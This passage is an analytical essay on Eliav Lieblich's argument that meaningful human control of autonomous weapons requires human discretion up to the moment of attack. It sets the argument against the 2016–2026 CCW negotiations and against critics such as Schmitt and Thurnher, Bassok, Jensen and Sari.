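# Eliav Lieblich's duty-of-discretion argument and the debate over meaningful human control of weapons

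## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the phrase "meaningful human control"

Eliav Lieblich is a professor of international law at Tel Aviv University who writes about the law on the use of force. In April 2016 he told state delegates in Geneva that human control over a weapon means human discretion over each lethal decision up to the moment of attack. He had developed this view in a chapter written with the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti.

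States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which the parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they decide to restrict. They still have no binding rule specific to autonomous weapons. Much of the argument has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase that states can easily support even though it is hard to define.

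### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose an officer launches a small armed drone over a twenty-kilometre stretch of road, with instructions to strike any tank it recognises in the next two hours, and then turns to other work. The officer chose the road, the hours and the type of target, but which vehicle the drone hits, and when, depends on its sensors and software. If a pilot remotely picks the vehicle and fires, the drone is not autonomous in this sense, even if software flies it to the spot.

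States did not agree on their own description of autonomous weapons until September 2026. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts described them as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The Group excluded cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

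The scope of this description is unclear. Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that an earlier draft covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. That would exclude, for example, a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery able to fire without it. Under the final text, the parts need only operate together. In a military network, one sensor may find a candidate target, a separate program may check it and another unit may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. This matters for decision-support software, which recommends targets or strikes but leaves the formal decision to a person. Such software would seem to fall outside the description as long as a person really chooses the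 target, but it might count as a component once someone connects it to a weapon that can fire unaided.

### The three rules at issue

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States, the main opponents of a new treaty, accept this. Three of the law's rules matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property, so a drone over a road has to distinguish a tank from a tractor.

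Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Nobody has a formula for this comparison, and both the harm and the advantage can change over time. A tank advancing on a town becomes a less valuable target if it runs out of fuel an hour later, and by then refugees may have reached it.

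The rules on precautions in attack come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It first requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

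When a pilot is at the controls, it is fairly clear who would cancel the attack. In the example of the road, the officer has gone back to other work, and either the software detects the refugees or nobody does. States that favour these weapons reply that software may well do better than a tired soldier. 日本時事新聞 reports that the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that the proper use of autonomous functions can lower the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. If the claim about accuracy is right, or becomes right, the case for keeping a person in the decision must rest on something other than error rates.

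### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and is named after the article of Additional Protocol I on the legal review of new weapons. In 2013 British ministers were saying that weapons would always remain under human control. In a paper responding to them, Article 36 asked what sort of control would count and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

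The group later explained the adjective with two premises. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts it, with no real awareness of what is happening, does not have substantive control. The word "meaningful" therefore excludes nominal control, but it leaves open how much a person must know, how close to the strike the decision must come, and whether one decision can cover many targets.

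That gap helps to explain the phrase's success. Hardly any government wants to argue against meaningful control. States that want a ban can say that autonomous weapons lack such control by definition, while states that are building these weapons can say that their officers already exercise it.

Something similar happened with the shorter phrase "human control" in September 2026, when states were preparing for that year's Review Conference, the CCW's five-yearly stocktaking. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records Austria insisting that humans must always remain in control and asking for negotiations on a protocol. In the same session, Russia called human control an important element in compliance with humanitarian law, but added that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves and that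 it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

States have not consistently agreed even on this much. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that Russia and the United States objected at an earlier session to references to human control in the outcome document. The phrase still has supporters, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which on 18 November 2026 was urging states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

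The American formula is slightly older. A Pentagon directive of November 2012, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording resembles Article 36's but allows a good deal more. A commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, whereas control suggests an ability to influence events afterwards. "Appropriate" also lets the level vary with the weapon and the setting, and for some functions it may be low. The directive does not require a person to approve each target.

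In the earlier example of the road, an officer who studied the traffic, knew how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank, and kept the window to two hours can make a strong case that they exercised appropriate judgment. It is much harder to say whether that officer had meaningful control over the strike on one particular vehicle ninety minutes later. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that by September 2025 delegates were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase that combines the two terms without choosing between them.

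### From informal meetings to the Group of Governmental Experts

The CCW's parties began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Lieblich spoke at the third, which Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired from 11 to 15 April 2016. The mandate published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gave the meeting little formal weight. Invited experts made presentations, the chair wrote a report in his personal capacity, and the meeting could agree by consensus on recommendations for later work. The Group of Governmental Experts did not yet exist, and delegates had no draft treaty to consider. Lieblich offered them an interpretation that did not commit any state.

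The Fifth Review Conference created the Group in December 2016, and it first met in November 2017. Its instructions have changed slowly since then. According to United Nations documents, the parties told it in December 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and in November 2023 they asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature. The Government of the Netherlands called this "a carefully crafted formula" in its *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted non-binding guidelines could both accept it.

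Over the next three years the Group spent thirty days in formal session on a "rolling text", a running draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put forward in 2024. Procedural problems hindered the talks more than once. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules for the parties' annual meeting in November 2024 only if observers faced restrictions, so the parties met informally. Support for a treaty still grew, and in September 2025 a group of 42 states said it was ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft.

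The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", with some reason, since there had been no common description of the weapons themselves for a decade. But consensus required major concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the text as "significantly watered down". According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the ICRC objected that the Group had reaffirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on the content of any prohibition or restriction, and that a ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had been dropped despite wide support.

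### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of Saturday 21 November, had to decide what the Group should do next. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a protocol within a year. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's comparison of the conference papers.

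| Proposal or decision | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
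| Decision adopted | An instrument of unsettled legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice one party's objection can block a text. A majority of nearly a hundred states therefore could only make concessions. Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account of these concessions in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which traces the wording through the last two days. A clear majority had backed the plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present could explain. Later versions provided for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol",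 and then dropped the presumption.

At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Much of this happened behind closed doors, and Løvold's account of Russia's reasons relies on what delegates told him. Other accounts broadly agree but differ somewhat on who did most of the blocking. A Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition and also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. A Swissinfo summary reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singles out the United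 States.

The conference's final document, which will be numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the Group two years. According to 日本時事新聞's reading of the adopted version, the Group is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to these weapons and how to put them into practice. It will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. The question of legal force returns to the Group too, and its report must recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

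The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed the outcome as "a significant step forward". Max Tegmark, who chairs a campaigning think tank, called it "an empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged states to take the matter to another forum. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss view has some merit. Under the 2021 mandate, states were already meant to "elaborate" possible measures, but the task then became the elements of an instrument and is now an instrument itself. That progress took five years, and nothing in the new mandate obliges a reluctant state to accept binding rules at the end of it.

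Voting in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, gives Tegmark's suggestion some support. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A treaty that began in the Assembly could avoid a veto, but like a CCW protocol it would bind only the states that joined, and some of the states whose weapons matter most voted no.

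The Group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027. It must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so either Russia or the United States could single-handedly block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

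## Lieblich's argument: control means discretion up to the moment of attack

*An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2014) first treated warfare as a kind of administrative action. It applied two principles that normally govern officials, the duty to exercise discretion before acting and the right to due process. A book chapter, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, developed the argument in August 2016. Lieblich had presented its main points in Geneva that April, and UNODA's programme lists him on 14 April in a session on human rights and ethics. Two days earlier, Richard Moyes of Article 36 had spoken in a session on definitions, which had "meaningful human control" on its agenda.

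### Why results and dignity are not enough

Lieblich and Benvenisti accept the common intuition that a machine should not decide to kill, but they find the usual explanations of it unsatisfying.

Some of the debate is about results. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that states should encourage them if they protect civilians at least as well as soldiers do. They note that soldiers panic, carry prejudices and make mistakes, and that a few are sadists. Opponents reply that software will not be able to apply the rules of distinction or proportionality in the foreseeable future, and that using it would remove compassion from the battlefield. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, the text of the Geneva talk, finds these concerns convincing but not decisive, because supporters can always imagine better software and answer examples of merciful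 soldiers with examples of cruel ones.

Other opponents argue from dignity and say that machine killing is wrong whatever the results. Lieblich sees two difficulties with this argument. First, if an attack run by people would kill ten civilians and the same attack run by a machine would kill six, someone who objects only on grounds of dignity has to prefer the ten deaths. Second, these opponents rely on ideas of justice and due process without explaining why those ideas apply in war, where soldiers may lawfully kill people who have had no hearing. Lieblich's own proposal is mainly an attempt to explain why they do.

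### War as a form of governance

Lieblich concedes that due process traditionally had no place in war. The Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its armies in 1863, treated the citizens of a hostile country as part of the enemy and subject to the hardships of war. If war is a struggle between two collectives, neither side owes individual consideration to the other's civilians.

He argues that most wars no longer fit this picture. Typically, an advanced military fights an armed group in a failing state or territory, and he expects states to use autonomous weapons in such conflicts. The civilians there have no accountable government to protect them. The attacking state decides their fate and has some capacity to spare them, so in Lieblich's view it owes them "diagonal" duties, which a state has toward individuals who are not its citizens. A state in this position acts less like one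 of two equal sovereigns and more like an executive agency with power over people.

Lieblich cites Benvenisti and Cohen (2014) for the idea that war is governance. In *War is Governance*, they ask why enemies bent on destroying each other's forces would obey rules that limit them. Their answer uses the principal–agent model, in which one party has to control another that acts on its behalf. They argue that international law makes armies easier to control, so states with massive armies gain the most from it in the long run. This seems to be mainly a claim about how states govern their own soldiers. It does not show that a state governs the foreign civilians its soldiers fire at. Lieblich has to rely on the argument about unprotected populations to show that, and this argument is much weaker for a war between two functioning states, such as Russia's war against Ukraine.

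Lieblich also cites the European Court of Human Rights' 2011 judgment in *Al-Skeini*, which concerned Iraqi civilians killed during the British occupation of Basra, as evidence that the legal idea of "control" is broadening, so that a state's duties could begin before it fully controls a territory. He also appeals to equal moral worth. A state need not treat enemy civilians as its own, but it may not treat them in ways it would never treat its own. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects based solely on automated processing. If states will not let a computer alone decide such matters for their own citizens, Lieblich doubts that they may let one decide whether foreigners live. The directive is a data protection law, so this is an analogy and probably not a strong one.

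### The duty of discretion

Administrative law requires officials who exercise governing power to consider each decision in light of the purpose for which the law grants that power, and of the rights and interests of the people affected in their particular circumstances. Officials therefore must not "fetter" their discretion by settling the answer in advance, without regard to the individual case. Lieblich calls the result bound discretion.

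He bases this on the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970, reported in 1971). The ministry had discretion to give grants for new industrial equipment but had made a rule not to pay for any item under £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Lord Reid held that an official with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears to an application". But he said a ministry that handles many similar cases may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided that it will "listen to anyone with something new to say". The officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, and the Lords let the £25 rule stand.

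The case therefore condemns only rules that nobody is prepared to reconsider. A person underneath a drone cannot apply to have a rule reconsidered, and the nearest equivalent is probably a fact that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, such as an ambulance that has lost its markings. On this reading, an army could follow quite a strict targeting rule as long as someone could notice the exceptional case before the weapon fired.

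Lieblich brings the duty into the law of war through the requirement of constant care in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I. A blog post published by the ICRC (2018) calls this requirement a general principle and treats humanitarian law as relevant even to functions of military systems other than selecting and attacking targets. Lieblich reads "constant care" as continuous discretion. The commander and subordinates must actively intend not to harm civilians and keep exercising discretion from planning the attack until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger. The more specific duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks also support this reading.

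This is Lieblich's interpretation, and he words it cautiously, calling constant care "reminiscent of" the administrative duty. Article 57(1) does not specify who must take the care, so a government could argue that it meets the requirement by building a machine designed to spare civilians. However, the next paragraph places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to mean people.

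Lieblich also draws on human rights law, which forbids the arbitrary deprivation of life and requires due process when a state limits a person's rights. He argues that a decision made through bound discretion is arbitrary in itself, even if it turns out well.

Lieblich offers two justifications for the duty. The first is respect, because an official who may take something as important as a life owes the person some consideration of their own case. The second is that discretion leads to better decisions. War is among the most complicated situations, and people cannot foresee such situations well enough to settle everything beforehand. An authority that never adjusts will therefore decide badly in the long run, even if a fixed rule gives the right answer in a particular case.

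These justifications may not free Lieblich entirely from the debate he set out to escape. Respect for the individual is close to the dignity objection, though he gives a reason why it applies in war. His point about quality is a claim about results over a longer period. If machines made better targeting decisions year after year, respect alone would have to justify the duty, and the hypothetical about ten deaths and six would apply again.

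### Why a program binds discretion

The remaining premise is that machines cannot exercise true discretion. Lieblich holds that discretion of this kind requires metacognition, the ability to reflect on and revise one's own reasoning, and that autonomous weapons lack it because they run on predetermined algorithms. For example, a soldier might have orders to fire on any vehicle that crosses a certain line. If a school bus crosses it, the soldier can see that whoever gave the order did not have this in mind. On Lieblich's account, a program would just apply the instruction. The state would have decided before the bus arrived, and the passengers would only be inputs to a decision process that was already complete.

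Lieblich and Benvenisti describe such a weapon as a "computerized proxy" through which a state exercises its power. They claim that machines will be incapable of true discretion "at least in the foreseeable future". In Geneva, Lieblich likewise concluded that states may not let autonomous weapons make final targeting or killing decisions as long as the weapons cannot exercise true discretion. The condition matters because newer AI has made the premise about metacognition harder to defend than it was in 2016.

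### Discretion by programmers and commanders

Schmitt and Thurnher had already published the most developed reply to this kind of argument in *Out of the loop* (2013). They accept that, for the foreseeable future, software is unlikely to make the subjective judgments that the law requires, but they deny that it needs to, because people still make those judgments, only earlier. A programmer decides how much expected harm to civilians is too much and turns that decision into numerical limits. If a possible attack would exceed the limits, the software breaks off or requests guidance from an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the limits to rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law. The commander then decides whether a weapon with those limits suits the place and the occasion, and the legal test is whether that decision was reasonable.

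Lieblich thinks anyone who argues this concedes his point. If the programmer exercised all the discretion months earlier, nobody exercises any when the weapon fires, which is when the duty requires it.

The two sides agree on more of the facts than one might expect. Schmitt and Thurnher write that in most cases the settings are fixed at launch, or once nobody can adjust them remotely. The longer it has been since a person last set them, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use the weapon generally becomes. For instance, a weapon might rely on a study of how people in an area usually move about, and their habits might have changed by the time it attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher treat this as one factor in whether the launch was reasonable, while Lieblich considers the absence of discretion at the time of the attack to be a breach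 in itself.

Lieblich separately addresses the case in which the commander, not the programmer, supplies the discretion. A commander who cannot predict how the weapon will behave has not really decided on the strikes that follow. People's well-documented tendency to rely on computers makes this worse. But if the commander can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, Lieblich argues, it is not sophisticated enough to satisfy distinction and proportionality. If someone can adjust it significantly up to the last minute, it may not be autonomous at all. He adds that rigid programming does not guarantee predictability, so a weapon could be both unsophisticated and unpredictable.

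This dilemma is weaker than it first appears, because "foresee" can mean predicting either the particular target or the kind of target. The captain of a warship may not know which incoming missile an automatic gun will hit, but may know very well that the gun fires only at small objects approaching at several hundred metres a second. The gun is simple, but it can still comply with the law because little over the open sea resembles a missile. A simple weapon fails Lieblich's test only in complicated surroundings.

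The dilemma is serious in a town, where no short list of features separates a fighter from a shopkeeper who keeps a rifle. Software trained on many examples might separate them better, but the commander would then know its error rate without knowing what the weapon will do in a particular street. Schmitt and Thurnher could count a low error rate towards a reasonable decision to launch, while Lieblich would still want someone to consider that particular street.

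Lieblich argues that a weapon cannot simply be left to stop when a case is too hard for it, because recognising a hard case is itself a substantive decision that takes discretion. This seems right about the most dangerous errors, in which the software is wrong but has high confidence. It is less persuasive about hazards that a sensor can measure. A weapon that holds fire whenever it detects more than two people near the target will stop in many cases that would trouble a human operator, even though it does not understand why.

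Lieblich also considers a robot that rescues people in dangerous areas and carries a weapon to protect itself. It would be strange to let a machine kill just to preserve itself, since that would amount to a right to kill in defence of property. The best argument for letting it use force is that anyone who destroys the robot is in effect killing the person it was about to save, so the robot would be acting in defence of another. Lieblich accepts this argument in a schematic case. In real life, someone has to establish that the apparent attacker is a real one and that the rescue depends on this robot, and both judgments take significant discretion.

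### Battlefields with only combatants

Some defenders of autonomous weapons point to deserts, the open sea and space, where there may be no civilians. If soldiers are lawful targets simply because they are soldiers, an attacker there seems to have nothing left to consider before killing them.

Lieblich acknowledges that lawyers have traditionally read the law this way. He replies that the usual moral justification for killing soldiers is the threat they pose. Even if an attacker may strongly presume that a soldier is a threat, the presumption is sometimes wrong. The law already forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because they have surrendered, are in captivity or are too badly wounded to resist. Someone has to judge whether the man lying beside the truck is in that condition.

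He also cites scholars who argue that soldiers should capture enemy fighters rather than kill them when they can. Such a duty would clearly require discretion, but Lieblich admits that it may be a proposal rather than existing law, and Schmitt, among others, rejects it. Lieblich and Benvenisti describe the problem as acute where civilians are at risk but only "arguably" present against enemy combatants. The rule on surrender and wounds supports Lieblich's argument better. He also makes the fair practical point that battlefields without civilians are uncommon, and that in wars against armed groups it takes a good deal of discretion to establish who is a combatant.

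### A shell in flight and a drone on a six-hour search

Lieblich's argument would not outlaw most weapons, even though nobody can recall a bullet or an ordinary artillery shell. He considers a human decision at launch generally sufficient for such weapons, for two reasons. The time between firing and impact is negligible, and a change that would call for a fresh decision is highly unlikely within it. Such weapons also follow simple physical rules and do not purport to exercise discretion.

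Suppose an officer studies a live picture of a mortar position in a farmyard at 14:00 and orders a gun crew to shell it. The shell lands 40 seconds later. A person could walk about 55 metres in that time, so a terrible accident is possible, but the scene will nearly always still be as the officer saw it.

At the same moment, a second officer launches the kind of loitering drone that Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, treat as the standard example of an autonomous weapon. The drone has six hours to search a valley for mortar teams, which its software recognises as small groups handling long tubes beside a pick-up truck. According to a report from that morning, the villagers have left.

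At 15:30 families start to come back. At 17:10 the mortar team abandons its truck, and a farmer takes it to move irrigation pipes. At 19:20 the drone detects two men unloading tubes from a pick-up and fires.

By 19:20, five hours and twenty minutes have passed, or 480 times the shell's 40-second flight. If the chance of an important change in any 40 seconds is one in a thousand, and each interval is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such change in that time is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 38 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but it illustrates how a risk that an officer can reasonably ignore for a shell becomes serious for the drone.

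Unlike a shell, the drone keeps observing the valley. Its designers may have programmed it to hold fire near children, in which case it might not have fired on the families. But nothing in its program concerns who owns the truck. A person watching the same picture could have made the same mistake, but could also have wondered why a mortar team was working beside a ditch.

Schmitt and Thurnher could well agree that this strike was unlawful, because it was unreasonable to let the drone search for six hours based on a morning report. They would presumably accept a twenty-minute search of an empty desert. Lieblich's duty of discretion would rule out the six-hour search from the start, even if the two men had turned out to be a mortar team.

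If the drone finds a real mortar team 40 seconds after launch, Lieblich cannot object to the delay, because it is the same as the shell's. He has to rely on the other part of his reply, that the first officer chose the farmyard while the second left the choice of target to the software. With a long-range cruise missile, a person chose the target, but much can change before the missile arrives. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American model with a range of up to 2,000 miles, a flight of nearly four hours at an airliner's speed. Lieblich's reasoning suggests that someone should keep the ability to divert it. The long search by drone is his strongest case because it combines a long delay with a choice that no person made.

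Landmines can also explode long after they are laid, and Lieblich does not defend them. He argues that the comparison, if it holds, shows what is wrong with landmines, which are perhaps indiscriminate precisely because they bind discretion. He thinks autonomous weapons could be worse in one respect. A reasonable commander knows that a mine is "dumb" and will probably restrict its use, but may assume that a sophisticated weapon's apparent discretion satisfies the law and so stop exercising their own.

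### How Lieblich reads "meaningful human control"

At the end of the talk, Lieblich applied the argument to two phrases the delegates were considering, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". He said that neither phrase is self-explanatory and that both need to be interpreted in light of what modern war has become. He read both as implying that humans "should make final targeting decisions when human lives are affected".

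The last few words probably exempt an automatic gun that shoots down an unmanned missile over open water, since it does not choose any person to kill. Otherwise the reading is demanding, and it removes most of the difference between the two phrases. Judgment before launch, which the American wording allows, would not be enough. Lieblich would require someone to consider the particular people at risk, and to still be able to do so when the weapon is about to fire. The officer who ordered the shelling meets this requirement to within 40 seconds, but the officer who launched the drone does not, however carefully they studied the valley at two o'clock.

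## Objections and rival accounts of why a human must decide

Under the duty of discretion, a soldier is something like an official who considers each case before acting. Critics have questioned whether soldiers do this, whether the law requires them to, and whether it is what makes a human decision valuable.

### Orders and the soldier's discretion

Bassok (2020) argues in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon* that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is, and so overlook that soldiers mostly do as they are told.

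Bassok relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who distinguished ordinary reasons for or against an action from "exclusionary" reasons, which are reasons not to act on some of the ordinary ones. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to guard a bridge until midnight. The private may think, perhaps correctly, that another bridge matters more. On Raz's account, the order is a reason not to act on that opinion at all, rather than one more consideration to weigh against it. Armies depend on orders working this way, since they could hardly coordinate thousands of people who each acted on their own view of the plan.

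If orders work this way, a soldier who receives one does not have to do what administrative law requires of an official. Bassok finds support in criminal law, where a soldier who commits a crime under orders may have a defence even if the order would have failed review under administrative law. The exception is a manifestly unlawful order, which the soldier must refuse. Bassok argues that recognising such an order does not take administrative discretion, because its wrongness will "pierce the human eye". The phrase echoes an Israeli military court's judgment on the Kafr Qasim massacre of 1956, in which border police shot villagers who were coming home from work, unaware of a new curfew. Recognising that this was wrong did not require balancing competing interests.

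Bassok argues that soldiers differ from machines because they have emotions. If military lawyers reviewed every order and cleared it under administrative law, Lieblich and Benvenisti's account would imply, according to Bassok, that a soldier carrying out those orders was no different from an autonomous weapon, because the lawyers would already have exercised the discretion. But the soldier would still differ from the weapon, because the soldier might be horrified by something the lawyers had approved and refuse to do it.

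Armies have moved some way towards this imagined world. In *Missing in Action* (2016), Bassok argued that lawyers' growing role in approving operations and soldiers' loss of a direct view of the battlefield make soldiers more likely to carry out some manifestly unlawful orders. Bassok (2023), in *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel*, adds that the lawyers' involvement lets combatants stop thinking about human rights, as long as they believe the military serves a democracy. These observations are also a problem for Bassok's own account, because if refusal depends on seeing the victim, a crew that fires at map coordinates offers little that a machine would not.

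Lieblich and Benvenisti do not seem to have published a reply, so this one is inferred from their earlier texts. The duty of discretion falls on the state, and an order only changes which of the state's agents exercises that discretion. The defence of superior orders concerns the soldier's punishment, so the state may have broken the law even if the soldier goes free. An order also excludes only some reasons. In the earlier example, the order to fire on vehicles excludes the soldiers' opinions about where the line should be, but probably not the fact that a school bus has crossed it.

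The law of precautions seems to support this last point. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, legal experts' restatement of the law on cyber operations, the duty to verify targets applies to those who plan or decide on attacks, but others must still take appropriate steps if they learn that a target is protected.

To make this reply, Lieblich would have to give up his claim that the duty extends to each subordinate. Bassok makes a good case that armies and criminal courts expect less than this of a private. It is more defensible to say that the armed force as a whole has a duty to keep someone in a position to notice the exceptional case and stop the attack.

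### What "constant care" can support

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, argues in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020) that the law of war does not require human judgment as such. He reviewed states' statements on the subject, many of them from the CCW talks, and found no consensus on the legal role of human decisions. He concluded that the law does not currently require a person to select and engage targets.

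In a companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen goes through Article 57 of Additional Protocol I clause by clause and concludes that it requires an analysis but does not specify who must perform it. He thinks the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law, not the "best application humanly possible". If a machine could tell fighters from civilians more accurately than any person, a rule that reserved the decision for people would lead to more civilian deaths.

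The argument from lack of consensus is the weaker of the two, because disagreement among states about what a treaty means does not show that the less demanding reading is correct. The disagreement does make it hard to present Lieblich's reading as settled law, and this has not changed much since 2020. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that the chair of the Geneva talks still described human judgment and control as a notion specific to these weapons, not an obligation under existing humanitarian law.

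Jensen's reading of Article 57 is the more serious challenge because he accepts much of what Lieblich's argument needs. He agrees that the duty of constant care is continuous and applies to autonomous systems. He also helped write the Tallinn Manual, which says that in cyber operations the duty requires "situational awareness at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". But he infers that the military must make sure the system itself can exercise constant care, which would mean that good engineering could satisfy the duty.

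Article 57(1) does not specify who must take constant care, so its wording does not settle the matter. But its scope counts against reading it as requiring continuous human discretion. It covers military operations in general, which, according to the official commentary, include any movement of troops with a view to combat. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, whom Jensen quotes, apply it to driverless military vehicles and conclude that designers must build them with civilian safety in mind. If constant care always meant human discretion, an army could not send ammunition to the front in a driverless lorry unless someone considered each turn. It seems more natural to read the provision as a duty of vigilance that becomes stricter as the danger grows.

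Article 57(1) protects only civilians, so it cannot support Lieblich's further claim that an attacker owes some consideration to enemy soldiers. He has to base that claim on human rights law and on the rule protecting soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

The duty to verify targets gives Lieblich better support, at least on timing. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object under attack. An officer may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. International judges reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The appeals chamber refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place and required a case-by-case assessment.

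Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification when launching a weapon that will later choose its own target, because there is no particular target to verify yet. This contradicts the ICRC's view that the user must assess the lawfulness of all possible strikes at activation. It also means Lieblich is right that the law requires something more after launch.

Sari cites Lieblich and Benvenisti's chapter as an example of the view that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law, and rejects that view. Sari argues that Article 57 allows the planners and decision-makers it addresses to use instruments to meet their obligations, and that its French text is not limited to natural persons. The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. According to Sari, a weapon implements this rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable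 level.

Sari still holds that attackers must involve a person where this is practicable and would make the identification more reliable, other things being equal, because they must do everything feasible to verify a target. He makes an exception where the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh any possible gain in protection. In that case he would allow the machine to do all the verification, provided it is good enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians.

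*So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* takes a middle position. Because the law judges attacks by what a reasonable military commander would do, the paper infers that a human must make an assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but it leaves open exactly where. Jensen raises a difficulty for Lieblich with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot attacks a target hidden by bad weather, relying on a briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. The pilot never gathers intelligence on the target or performs a legal analysis. Lieblich can answer that other people examined that particular target before the flight. Even so, the example shows that modern armies already separate the person who considers a target from the person who releases the weapon.

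Article 57 seems to support individual consideration after launch, at least when a weapon picks its own target. The further claim that a human must do the considering is compatible with the article but does not follow from it, so it needs an argument about why human decisions matter.

### The freedom to hold fire

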